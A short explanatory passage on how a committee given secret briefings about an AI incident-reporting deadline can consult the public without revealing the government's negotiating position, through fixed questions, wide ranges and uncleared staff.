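A committee that has received secret briefings can still consult the public, provided its questions don't reveal what it knows. Suppose ministers have privately told it that Britain would accept a 60-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents. If the committee then asks the public whether 60 hours is too long, foreign officials will guess that Britain is willing to accept that deadline.

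The safest method is to settle the questions before the briefing and not change them afterwards. The committee could ask members of a panel whether they would prefer a quick warning with few details or a fuller report later, and who should receive it. If the questions need figures, the committee could offer a wide range, from 12 hours to a week, and say that none of them represents the government's position. Staff who haven't seen the secret papers should draft the questions and write up the answers.

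The committee can publish those answers in full and give ministers a confidential note comparing the answers with the negotiating position. If most of the panel wanted a warning within a day, members could press ministers in private on why they would accept 60 hours.
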